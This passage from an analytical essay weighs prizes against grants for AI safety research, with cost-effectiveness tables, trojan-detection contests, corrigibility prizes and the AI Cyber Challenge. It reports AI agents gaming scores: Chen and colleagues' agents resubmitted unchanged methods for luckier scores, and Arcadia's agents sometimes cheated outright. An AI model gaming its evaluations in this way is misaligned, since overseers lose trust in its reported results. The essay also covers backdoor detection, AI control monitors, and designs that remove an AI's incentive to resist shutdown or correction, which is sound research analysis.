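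| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist and the student are hypothetical people, each with ten times the average ability, who study trojans instead of something with no relevance to safety. Readers wondered how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 research years. Oliver Z, of the Center for AI Safety, confirmed that ten times the relevance and ten times the ability make it worth about 100. The discount over that year and productivity slightly below the scientist's peak reduce this to 84. Another reader found every ability setting in the public code's parameter files set to 1 and couldn't tell where the tenfold ability came in.

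The student's figure is low mainly because of the weight for students. A commenter who explained the calculation multiplied the same 100 by 0.1 for being a student, 0.5 for productivity, five years, and 0.5 for discounting:

100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5.

The commenter added that correcting the rough inputs would lower this to about 8.4. But a 20% discount averages about 0.6 over five years, not 0.5, and using 0.6 would raise the result to 15. The published 8.7 would require the student's productivity and research hours together to average only 29% of a scientist's at their peak. The explanation therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the gap between the scientist and the student.

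Raising the student's weight from 0.1 to 0.67, the value for the same person after graduation, would increase the benefit to about 58 QARYs, or 230 per $1 million, making the student better value than the scientist. Oliver Z defended the tenfold gap by saying that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average doctoral student. That is weak support, because scientists have had more years to collect citations and the student in this comparison is supposed to be exceptional.

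The estimate for the funded student also excludes any career in safety after the five funded years on trojans, while the contest's estimate includes small changes in its entrants' research over the next 60 years. If the student were certain to stay on trojans, the years after graduation would add roughly 98 QARYs, bringing the total to about 430 per $1 million, slightly more than the contest.

### Why the social event came first

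A reader ran the public code and printed how many people each event reached and their total in scientist-equivalents. The run gave 21 QARYs for the contest instead of the published 26, but matched the published benefits for the other two events.

| Event | People | Weight in scientists | Cost per scientist of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | 310 | 680 | $8 |
| Workshop | 590 | 1,100 | $100 |
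| Trojan Detection Challenge | 210 | 65 | $1,000 |

The last column almost entirely determines the ranking of the three events. Professors are more likely to drop in on a social event than to enter a trojan contest, and the model counts each professor as a hundred engineers. The team counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes.

The social also has to change what its attendees work on. The reader traced this effect to one line of the code, which adds 0.2 × 3 to 0.2 × 100 and divides the result by 400 attendees. The reader took the second term, which accounts for nearly all of the effect, to mean that about 100 people each gained 0.2 QARYs. Since some topics have a relevance of 100, it could instead mean a one-in-five chance that a single attendee takes up such a topic. Either way, the figure of 29,000 depends on a guess about the effect of one evening. The reader also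 noticed that the code divides by 400 although the model expects about 310 attendees.

The workshop estimate depends on similarly fine-grained guesses. People familiar with the workshop thought it would cause, on average, 0.05 papers on topics with a relevance of 100 and 0.25 papers on topics with a relevance of 10. When a reader asked where such numbers came from, the team agreed that it should have surveyed participants before and after, but argued that the ranking didn't depend much on these guesses. The assumed effects differed only about twofold between programmes, while the cost per participant differed about twentyfold.

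The reader replied that this holds only if the effects are similar. If workshops changed people's research 100 times as often as socials did, the ranking would reverse. The reader is right, because the assumption that the effects are similar is also a guess.

Even if the estimate for the social were accurate, a funder couldn't spend $500,000 on social events at the same rate, because a conference has only so many professors to invite. The team says socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes, and it doesn't recommend dropping the contest.

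### What would change the result

The contest has to produce about 11 QARYs to match the scientist, since 11 ÷ 0.065 is about 170. The team estimated that it produces 26, so the contest would do worse than the scientist if that estimate is more than 2.4 times the true value.

The result depends most on the assumed 2% shift in later research. If an entrant counts as one scientist and spends 40 hours on the contest, the work itself adds about 0.1 QARYs, because 2% of a year's research has a relevance of 10 instead of 5.05. The later shift adds about 0.44 QARYs, before allowing for people who leave AI. So if 40 hours is typical, roughly four-fifths of the contest's benefit comes from the later shift. Without that shift, the contest would produce about 5 QARYs. With a shift of 0.6%, the contest would match the funded scientist.

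The next table changes one assumption at a time. Every row after the first is a rough recalculation from the published figures and assumes that each entrant spends 40 hours.

| Change to the model | Contest | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 170 |
| Entrants return to their old topics afterwards | 70 | 170 |
| The contest's cost includes entrants' time at $50 an hour | 56 | 170 |
| Research loses 30% of its value each year | 280 | 160 |
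| The scientist has average ability | 390 | 17 |
| The scientist would have spent half the year on trojans anyway | 390 | 83 |
| The scientist has a 31% chance of staying on trojans for good | 390 | 390 |

The published estimate leaves entrants' unpaid time out of the cost. Including all of that time would overstate the cost, because the model already subtracts the value of any research entrants give up. But the model does not account for the evenings or paid work an engineer gives up, so a fair figure for the contest is probably between 56 and 390.

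The last row favours grants most. A scientist paid to work on a topic for a year learns about it and might well continue, so if the contest gets credit for lasting changes in what people work on, the grant should too. Most of MATS's earlier alumni work in the field, though many would have done so anyway. A 31% chance that a grant permanently changes someone's topic is high but not absurd, and it would be enough to erase the contest's lead.

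The team warns that two plausible views about which topics matter could change the results by more than a thousandfold. Much of this uncertainty cancels out in the comparison between the contest and the scientist, because both work on trojans. If trojans had a relevance of 1 instead of 10, both estimates would fall to about a tenth and the contest would keep nearly the same lead. The relevance of trojans therefore matters much more for deciding whether to fund either of them than for choosing between them.

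A contest's estimated benefit depends heavily on its topic. The team also modelled a hypothetical prize for research on power aversion, with $15,000 less in prize money than the trojan contest, and estimated that it would produce 490 QARYs for $50,000, or 9,900 per $1 million. That is 19 times the benefit of the trojan contest, although the topic is only ten times as relevant. One likely reason is that few entrants would already be working on power aversion, so nearly all of the 2% shift would be new. A scientist funded to work on power aversion would also produce ten times the benefit of one working on trojans, about 1,700 QARYs per $1 million. The 9,900 estimate depends on an organiser being able to turn power aversion into a contest that rewards useful work, which may be much harder than planting trojans.

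The team tested some of its less controversial inputs. It changed the gap in value between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about 3.2, and changed the hours per entry, the number of people per entry and the share of senior entrants by a factor of about 1.8 each. It called the contest's results "somewhat stable" on a logarithmic scale. That is reassuring about the more than eightfold gap between the contest and the workshop, but not about the contest's lead over the scientist, which could be reversed by a change too small to stand out on a logarithmic chart.

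### Hours instead of results

The model measures how much labour a payment attracts and where that labour goes, but not whether anyone solves the problem. A contest in which every team fails gets the same number of QARYs as one that produces a perfect detector, provided people spend the same time on both. This is an odd way to value an inducement prize, because it counts only the work the prize draws to a topic.

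Counting hours also ignores duplication. If ten teams try the same method, the model counts all their hours, although the last nine teams may add almost nothing. Most of the ELK entries overlapped in this way. A lone scientist can also repeat other people's work, but a contest gives many people the same task at the same time.

On the other hand, the model counts the organisers' labour as a cost but leaves what they made out of the benefit. Mazeika and colleagues proposed a dataset of more than 6,000 networks for the contest, and the organisers' finding that hidden trojans could still be detected is useful to people who never entered. If the dataset saved ten later teams a month each of one average scientist's work, and they spent that time on other trojan research, it would be worth about 8 QARYs, nearly a third of the contest's estimated benefit. A funded scientist might release a dataset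 too, but the model already values the scientist's working time at 100 times the average.

### Student programmes and AI Safety Camp

The same team applied the model to programmes for students.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
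| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The Atlas figure is the least reliable because the team couldn't consult the programme's main organisers. Atlas also had aims besides technical safety research, and the model doesn't count them.

The stipends are the most relevant comparison for a funder choosing between prizes and grants, because they are small grants that pay undergraduates to do safety research. In the model they produce 340 QARYs per $1 million, close to the contest's 390. The results therefore show that cheap programmes look better than expensive ones, whether the money comes as a prize or as a stipend. They don't show that contests are better value than grants.

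Discounting also lowers the stipends' estimated value more than the contest's, because undergraduates take years to become researchers. Before the final stage, which includes the discount, the estimates were 18,000 QARYs per $1 million for the stipends and 5,500 for the contest. Someone who values research ten years from now nearly as much as research today would probably choose the stipends.

AI Safety Camp wasn't in the original model, but Holton, who worked on Arb Research's study of the camp, converted its results into QARYs in an online discussion. Holton took the study's upper figure of $30,000 per additional researcher and assumed that each would do ten QARYs of work, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter objected that this was much too high. At a 20% annual discount rate, even an endless career is worth five years of present research, and the model counts an engineer's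 work as a tenth of a scientist's.

Holton then reduced the ten years to about 4.5 and assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists, ignoring the rest:

333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million.

Holton added that a three-year delay before people start research would halve this again, to about 37.

The contest's five- to tenfold advantage in value over the camp depends on the relevance assigned to each one's research. Holton's calculation implicitly uses a relevance of 1 for the new researchers' work and 10 for the contest's work on trojans. If the camp's researchers also worked on trojans, the camp would produce about 750 QARYs per $1 million, or 375 with the delay, and the second figure is almost the same as the contest's.

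Holton also agreed with a commenter that funders can't cleanly compare the cost per researcher of programmes that reach people at different stages. Many participants go from the camp to MATS, so the two programmes may depend on each other. A contest and a grant could be linked in the same way, if an entrant becomes interested in trojans through the contest and then needs a grant to continue. Crediting the entrant's whole career to both would count it twice.

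### Data that could replace the guesses

A contest organiser could replace several of the guesses with answers to a short form asking entrants for their job, the hours they spent, what they would otherwise have done with the time, and what they had worked on in the past two years. Public records don't contain this information. For example, the hosting site for the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge lists 128 participants in its red-teaming track for large models, but not how many were professors, also entered another track, or did any serious work.

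Combining the form with the contest's scores would also test the weights for different jobs. If engineers' entries score as well as professors' after similar hours, it makes little sense to count a professor's hour as a hundred times more valuable, at least for that kind of task.

The 2% shift is much harder to measure. The team recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't take part. Suppose 5% of comparable researchers would start working on trojans anyway, and the contest raises this to 6%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 8,000 people in each group, and the contest had perhaps 200. It would be more practical to find the one or two entrants who did change topic, ask them why, and check their answers against their earlier publications and job applications.

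The lasting effect of a grant should be easier to measure, because it has to be much larger to justify the cost. A funder could compare funded and unfunded applicants, as suggested earlier for MATS's waiting list. About 30 people in each group would be enough to detect the 31-point gap at which the scientist ties with the contest, if 10% of the unfunded applicants and 41% of the funded ones were studying the topic two years after the money ended.

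## Which problems suit a contest, and how the two can be combined

The Center for AI Safety's model valued a contest on power aversion at about 25 times as much per dollar as one on trojans, but only by assuming that somebody could turn power aversion into a workable contest. A funder can examine that assumption for any problem by asking six questions:

- Is the goal clear enough to write down before anyone starts?
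- Is checking an answer much cheaper than finding one?
- Is it hard to tell in advance who will solve the problem?
- Can outsiders afford to try?
- Will the score survive people who try to game it?
- Can the field tolerate rivals keeping their work secret until the deadline?

Money can make up for some of the failures. A funder can give computing credits to people who can't afford to enter, or pay entrants to share what they find. More money doesn't help when nobody can state the goal, because a larger prize only makes people work harder on whatever the rules reward.

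| Question | Planted trigger | Stated theorem | Hardware that verifies computing use | Meaning of corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Cheap checking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unknown solver | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Affordable for outsiders | For small models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard to game | With a good published test | If the statement is right | Only after serious attacks | No |
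| Secrecy tolerable | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |

Trigger recovery is a nearly ideal contest problem. Jane Street's puzzle lacked a published test, and the 2023 trojan challenge rewarded strings that worked even if they weren't the real trigger, but an organiser can fix both faults. Delaney worries more about how long any topic in interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) will stay relevant. Researchers have lost interest in sparse autoencoders, a once-popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, and a prize that specified them would have lost relevance too. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping contests short and rewarding recovery of the trigger by any method.

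A theorem is even easier to check, because a program can verify every step of a proof if the organiser writes the statement in a formal language. But the statement itself may be flawed. Suppose a funder offers $100,000 for a proof that any AI meeting a list of reasonable conditions will let people shut it down. If two of the conditions contradict each other, no AI can meet them all, so the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. An entrant who noticed this could collect the money with a valid but useless proof. This could easily happen, since Maximilian Snyder's prizewinning proof showed that two sensible rules about shutdown do conflict. The organiser should therefore supply an example that meets all the conditions, and pay specialists to look for flaws in the statement before announcing the prize.

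Delaney thinks the most promising category for a prize is hardware that verifies how people use computing power. Countries or companies that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to check that data centres were complying. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for retrofitting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Delaney suggests either a prize for a working prototype or an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a set number of devices if someone makes them.

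Engineers could specify much of what such a device must do, but it has to withstand an owner who wants to defeat it and can open the case. Testing it therefore means hiring people to break it, and a device that survives three months of attacks might fail in the fourth. Building one would also be too expensive for most outsiders. A mixture would probably work better than a plain prize: grants for several prototypes, a purchase commitment for any that pass, and bounties for anyone who breaks one. Whirlpool lost the refrigerator prize because of poor sales, a risk the funder would carry under a purchase commitment. The bounties would need careful handling because publishing a successful attack would help people cheat, and Delaney warns that public prizes suit sensitive areas poorly.

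Corrigibility fails most of the test. An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it is willing to let people correct it, but researchers disagree about what that involves. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who runs a fund for work on the subject, sees it as a broad disposition that includes volunteering one's own flaws and preferring straightforward plans. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms complains that many people reduce it to obeying commands or shutting down when asked, and admits that to a first approximation "nobody understands corrigibility". An essay takes few resources to write, so a contest would attract entries, but the judges would have to pick the right answer while confused about the subject. Competitors would also keep half-formed ideas to themselves, when other people's objections would help most.

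### Making an open question checkable

A funder can sometimes avoid this problem by replacing the open question with a formal one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a goal as corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goal. This definition is precise enough for someone to propose a solution and for others to look for flaws in it.

Hudson's solution changes how the AI earns its reward. Suppose an AI expects 10 points if it keeps its present goal and 4 if its trainers change it. It would give up as many as 6 points to block the change. Under Hudson's scheme, the AI first predicts what it would earn if it could block changes without losing any points. If it accepts the changes, that prediction sets its reward. It expects 10 points either way, so it gains nothing by resisting. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation*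 reports that the method works for nearly any goal without reducing performance.

A contest could set a harder formal target. One list of conditions in the literature requires an AI to shut down when told to, never stop people from pressing the shutdown button, never press it itself, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its task. Existing proposals meet only some of these conditions, so a funder could offer a prize for a design that provably meets all of them.

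Such a design might still be unsafe. In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, Ryan Carey argued that corrigibility isn't quite what a safety guarantee needs, even if shutdown is the only concern. The AI has to obey an instruction to shut down, but people also have to stay alert enough to give one, and the AI has to avoid situations in which stopping would cause a disaster, as it could midway through landing an aircraft.

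Hudson's definition also covers less than the broad disposition that interests Harms. Even so, Harms gave the paper $14,000 and called it perhaps the clearest advance of the past year (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026). Harms expects formal mathematics to play a limited part in building real systems but values it for testing intuitions, and was disappointed that almost no grant applicants proposed any. This suggests using grants first, to pay people to work out a formal version of an idea and argue about whether it captures what matters, and offering a prize once specialists mostly agree that it does.

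The same approach can work for experiments. Delaney proposes a contest in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's harmful actions with a minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. The score would be clear, but its usefulness would depend on how well the organisers' harmful model resembled a real one. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench contest started one step earlier and paid for the tests themselves.

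Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment as a whole in enough detail. One alternative is a prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that someone has solved the problem. Delaney doesn't favour relying on such a prize, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

### Paying along the way

The Vesuvius Challenge rewarded small steps without encouraging secrecy. It offered more than $1 million for reading ancient scrolls from Herculaneum that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned to charcoal. Particle accelerators had scanned the rolled-up papyrus, and entrants wrote software to find the text in the scans. Besides a grand prize, the organisers offered smaller progress prizes for useful tools and for solving parts of the problem, and winners had to make their work public. In nine months,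 the readable text grew from one or two blotchy letters to 15 columns with more than 2,000 characters.

The sharing rule gave everyone the same labelling tools, so teams didn't each have to build their own. The progress prizes also gave people money while they still needed it. Luke Farritor, one of the grand prize winners, spent an earlier prize on the computers that trained the winning model. For the slow work of tracing layers of papyrus in the scans, the organisers dropped prizes, hired three full-time workers and published what they produced.

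This doesn't show that the prize did better than grants would have. Brent Seales, the computer scientist whose research laid the groundwork, had received public grants for two decades. Sceptics point out that the winning software was fairly small and relied on image models that had only recently become good enough. Releasing the scans with the same publicity but no prize might have been enough.

Even with progress prizes, people must pay for their first step themselves. A funder can cover part of that cost in advance, and a modest amount of upfront money can replace much more prize money. In the earlier example, risk-averse researchers with $200,000 each would stake $50,000 only for a prize of at least $12.3 million. The table shows the effect of first paying part of each researcher's costs.

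| Upfront payment to each of ten researchers | Prize needed | Funder's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.3 million | $8 million |
| $25,000 | $1.18 million | $1.02 million |
| $40,000 | $228,000 | $548,000 |
| $50,000 | None | $500,000 |

Paying the whole cost upfront is cheapest for the funder, but it leaves researchers with no financial reason to work hard. If the funder pays $40,000 upfront instead, it spends about 10% more, but every researcher still covers part of the cost and can win a prize. This arrangement is safer if the $40,000 comes as computing credits.

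DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used credits of this kind. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes how teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Each team received a budget for computing and language-model queries, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second. The top two teams spent the most on queries, so without these budgets the contest might have favoured whoever could afford the most computing. Prizes totalled $29.5 million, and finalists had to agree to release their systems, according to DARPA (2024).

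CyberScoop reports that Team Atlanta won $4 million in the final, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The organisers set aside another $1.4 million for later demonstrations of the technology. Teams lost points for inaccurate patches, which discouraged guessing. Trail of Bits believes this rule helped it take second place.

| Planted flaws | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
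|---|---|---|
| Found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

The published percentages for the final vary because the organisers counted the planted flaws in two ways. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. The table uses the count of 63 from ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, which is consistent with the percentages on DARPA's results page. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. Results improved greatly over the year, but language models also improved and the final used different programs, so not all of the gain can be credited to the prize.

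DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, and compares this with bounties for single flaws that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the contest look cheaper than it was, because most successes must have been repeats or separate steps on the same flaw. Teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, which at $152 each means about 2,360 successes, but they found only 72 different flaws. The cost per distinct flaw was about $5,000 in computing, or about $410,000 in prize money. The second figure understates the contest's value because it leaves out any flaws the released systems find after the contest.

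A funder can also award a prize first and a grant second. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, which closes on 1 May 2027, offers $20,000 for the best research on how AI systems treat one another, along with two further prizes, follow-on funding and an invitation to a workshop for finalists. As in the models of follow-on contracts, the later funding is part of the reward. This suits an open-ended question fairly well, because the judges only have to decide whose work deserves more support, after reading a substantial piece of it.

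### Grants first and prizes for finished work

Harms's fund reverses that order. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promises at least $200,000 for the year, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. A typical grant of $5,000 to $35,000 gets a project started, and if the work turns out well, the project can win a prize later, possibly more than once. Prizes need no application, so researchers don't spend time on proposals that fail.

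Harms gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. The first $75,000 went to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams, or about $6,000 per team. Harms deliberately passed over famous contributors such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in favour of people who were still establishing themselves.

These first awards can't have caused much of the work they rewarded. Hudson's paper, for example, appeared in October 2025, before the fund existed. The awards' value depends on whether researchers now expect more prizes. Harms describes the present awards as ad hoc and the judgement of one person, but wants them to become regular, predictable and large. A 10% chance of winning $14,000 is worth $1,400 on average, which might persuade a researcher to finish a paper but not to take six months off work.

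The fund also hopes that investors will pay for research in return for a share of any later prize. That would move the risk away from researchers, but prizes are still too small for investors to break even. If an investor puts $25,000 into each project and one in five wins, the average prize has to reach $125,000 for the investor to break even, which is more than the fund paid in its first two rounds combined.

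The grants carry the opposite risk. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, many recipients are new to AI safety and may well produce little of importance. Harms sees this as a good sign because the fund exists partly to bring in outsiders. A funder can limit the loss by keeping the first grant small and saving more money for finished work, provided newcomers can live on a small grant in the meantime.

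### A prize for inspections

In October 2026, the non-profit SFC offered a prize of between $5 million and $20 million for non-governmental organisations that get leading AI laboratories to help inspect one another's safety before they deploy their models, according to the Chinese news report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (Yang, 2026). The prize rewards securing this cooperation rather than producing a research result. An independent auditor would start and supervise each inspection. A rival laboratory would work for the auditor as a contractor, supplying experts, computing and AI systems, and the inspected laboratory would have to consent. The inspections would look for dangers such as leaks from a laboratory or data escaping from a sandbox, a closed testing environment.

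The investor Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If other funders give $10 million, the total will be $20 million.

Few organisations could do this work, which might favour a grant. But nobody knows whether the laboratories will agree to inspections, and with a prize the funder pays only if the inspections take place. However, an auditor working for a prize could negotiate well for a year and earn nothing because one laboratory's lawyers refused. A small grant for the negotiations, in addition to the prize, would make more auditors willing to try.

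Confirming that an inspection took place is much easier than telling whether it was thorough. Two laboratories that inspect each other both benefit from being lenient, so thoroughness depends heavily on the supervisor's independence. One possible safeguard, borrowed from the backdoor contests, is for the supervisor to plant a few weaknesses, with a laboratory's consent, and see how many the inspectors find.

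### When attempts become cheap

AI systems can now make many attempts at a problem cheaply. Suppose an attempt costs $50,000 and a judge spends three hours on the result at $100 an hour. Judging is then less than 1% of the total cost. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500, judging becomes 37.5% of the total, and far more people will enter. Judging a thousand entries would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

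Even very small prizes can now attract entries. In 2007, the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes, and nobody tried. Nearly 20 years later, an AI agent emailed him six errors on behalf of its user, as Lisi recounts in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*. Lisi paid, although the errors had entered the notes long after the contest began. He thinks people can no longer compete with AI at checking mathematics, and notes that machines have already claimed one of the Clay Millennium Prizes for famous problems.

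*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how far this extends to safety research. The study covered ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and shared the result with the others.

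The scoring was harder to game than in most of the contests described earlier. It combined three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made the model less capable, and kept one test hidden from the agents. Combining tests mattered because agents that worked on only one test produced methods that didn't carry over to others.

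For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Running five agents for that long cost $128 at about $4 an hour each, excluding graphics processors. One human idea cost up to $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

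Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with human researchers, but its setup was closer to comparing a contest with a stack of grant proposals. The agents could test and revise about 150 methods for each fault, while the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a score. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but the best agent method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Still, starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results, so those ideas don't seem to have contained much that the agents lacked.

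So if a problem has a good test, a funder may not need entrants, because it can rent the agents and make the attempts itself. One of the main reasons to use a prize is that researchers know their own ability better than the funder does, but this matters less if everyone is using the same model. The attempts would also overlap, since 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used a single published technique. A contest would still be worthwhile if outsiders had better agents or better ideas for directing them. Otherwise the money would be better spent on new tests, which the agents need before they can start.

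When attempts take little effort, noisy scores are also easier to exploit. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. If the random error in a score is typically two points, someone who submits the same entry 100 times can expect a best score about five points too high. Organisers can prevent this by limiting submissions and rescoring the finalists on fresh data.

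### Open-ended questions and human judges

There is much less reason to expect the same gains on open-ended questions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, but solutions to that problem could also be scored. Neither experiment tested a question like what corrigibility means, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

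*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such research could go wrong even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage it. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers don't think to look for. Copies of one model share the same training, so a hundred papers that agree may all contain the same error.

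This argument doesn't rest on measurements, but early experience at the research organisation Arcadia Impact fits it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which agents produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes per run, written in dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. Agents also tended to raise the score while missing the spirit of the question, and sometimes cheated outright.

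A panel-judged contest would therefore receive more entries, with errors that are harder to spot, while the number of good judges stayed the same. Language models can't yet reliably stand in for those judges, given their poor results on TASTE.

Grantmakers have the same problem with applications. In the fund's first round, Harms received more than 100 applications requesting over $2.4 million in total, and thought about 75% of them were unpromising. Many were obviously AI-written, which Harms counts against an applicant because it often indicates low effort or weak judgement. Harms regrets that this also penalises talented outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application.

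Harms then had Claude assess 93 of the applications independently. They disagreed about whether the applicant was promising in 21% of cases, and after a closer look Harms sided with Claude in more than half of those. The check took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application. It was useful for prompting second thoughts, but the overall level of agreement means little because, as Harms points out, labelling every application "Not Promising" would have produced more agreement. Claude was also too easily impressed by applicants whose software did what they claimed, which was little evidence of whether the research was any good.

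Grantmakers can protect themselves by relying on an applicant's track record, but that favours people they already know. A contest with a checkable answer has an advantage here because the organiser doesn't need to care who wrote an entry, or whether a person wrote it. For open-ended work, a funder could use such a contest to screen newcomers, then interview those who do well about how they reached their answer and what they would try next. Harms held video calls with some finalists for a similar reason. An interview takes perhaps an hour, and an applicant who let an agent do all the thinking will struggle with it.
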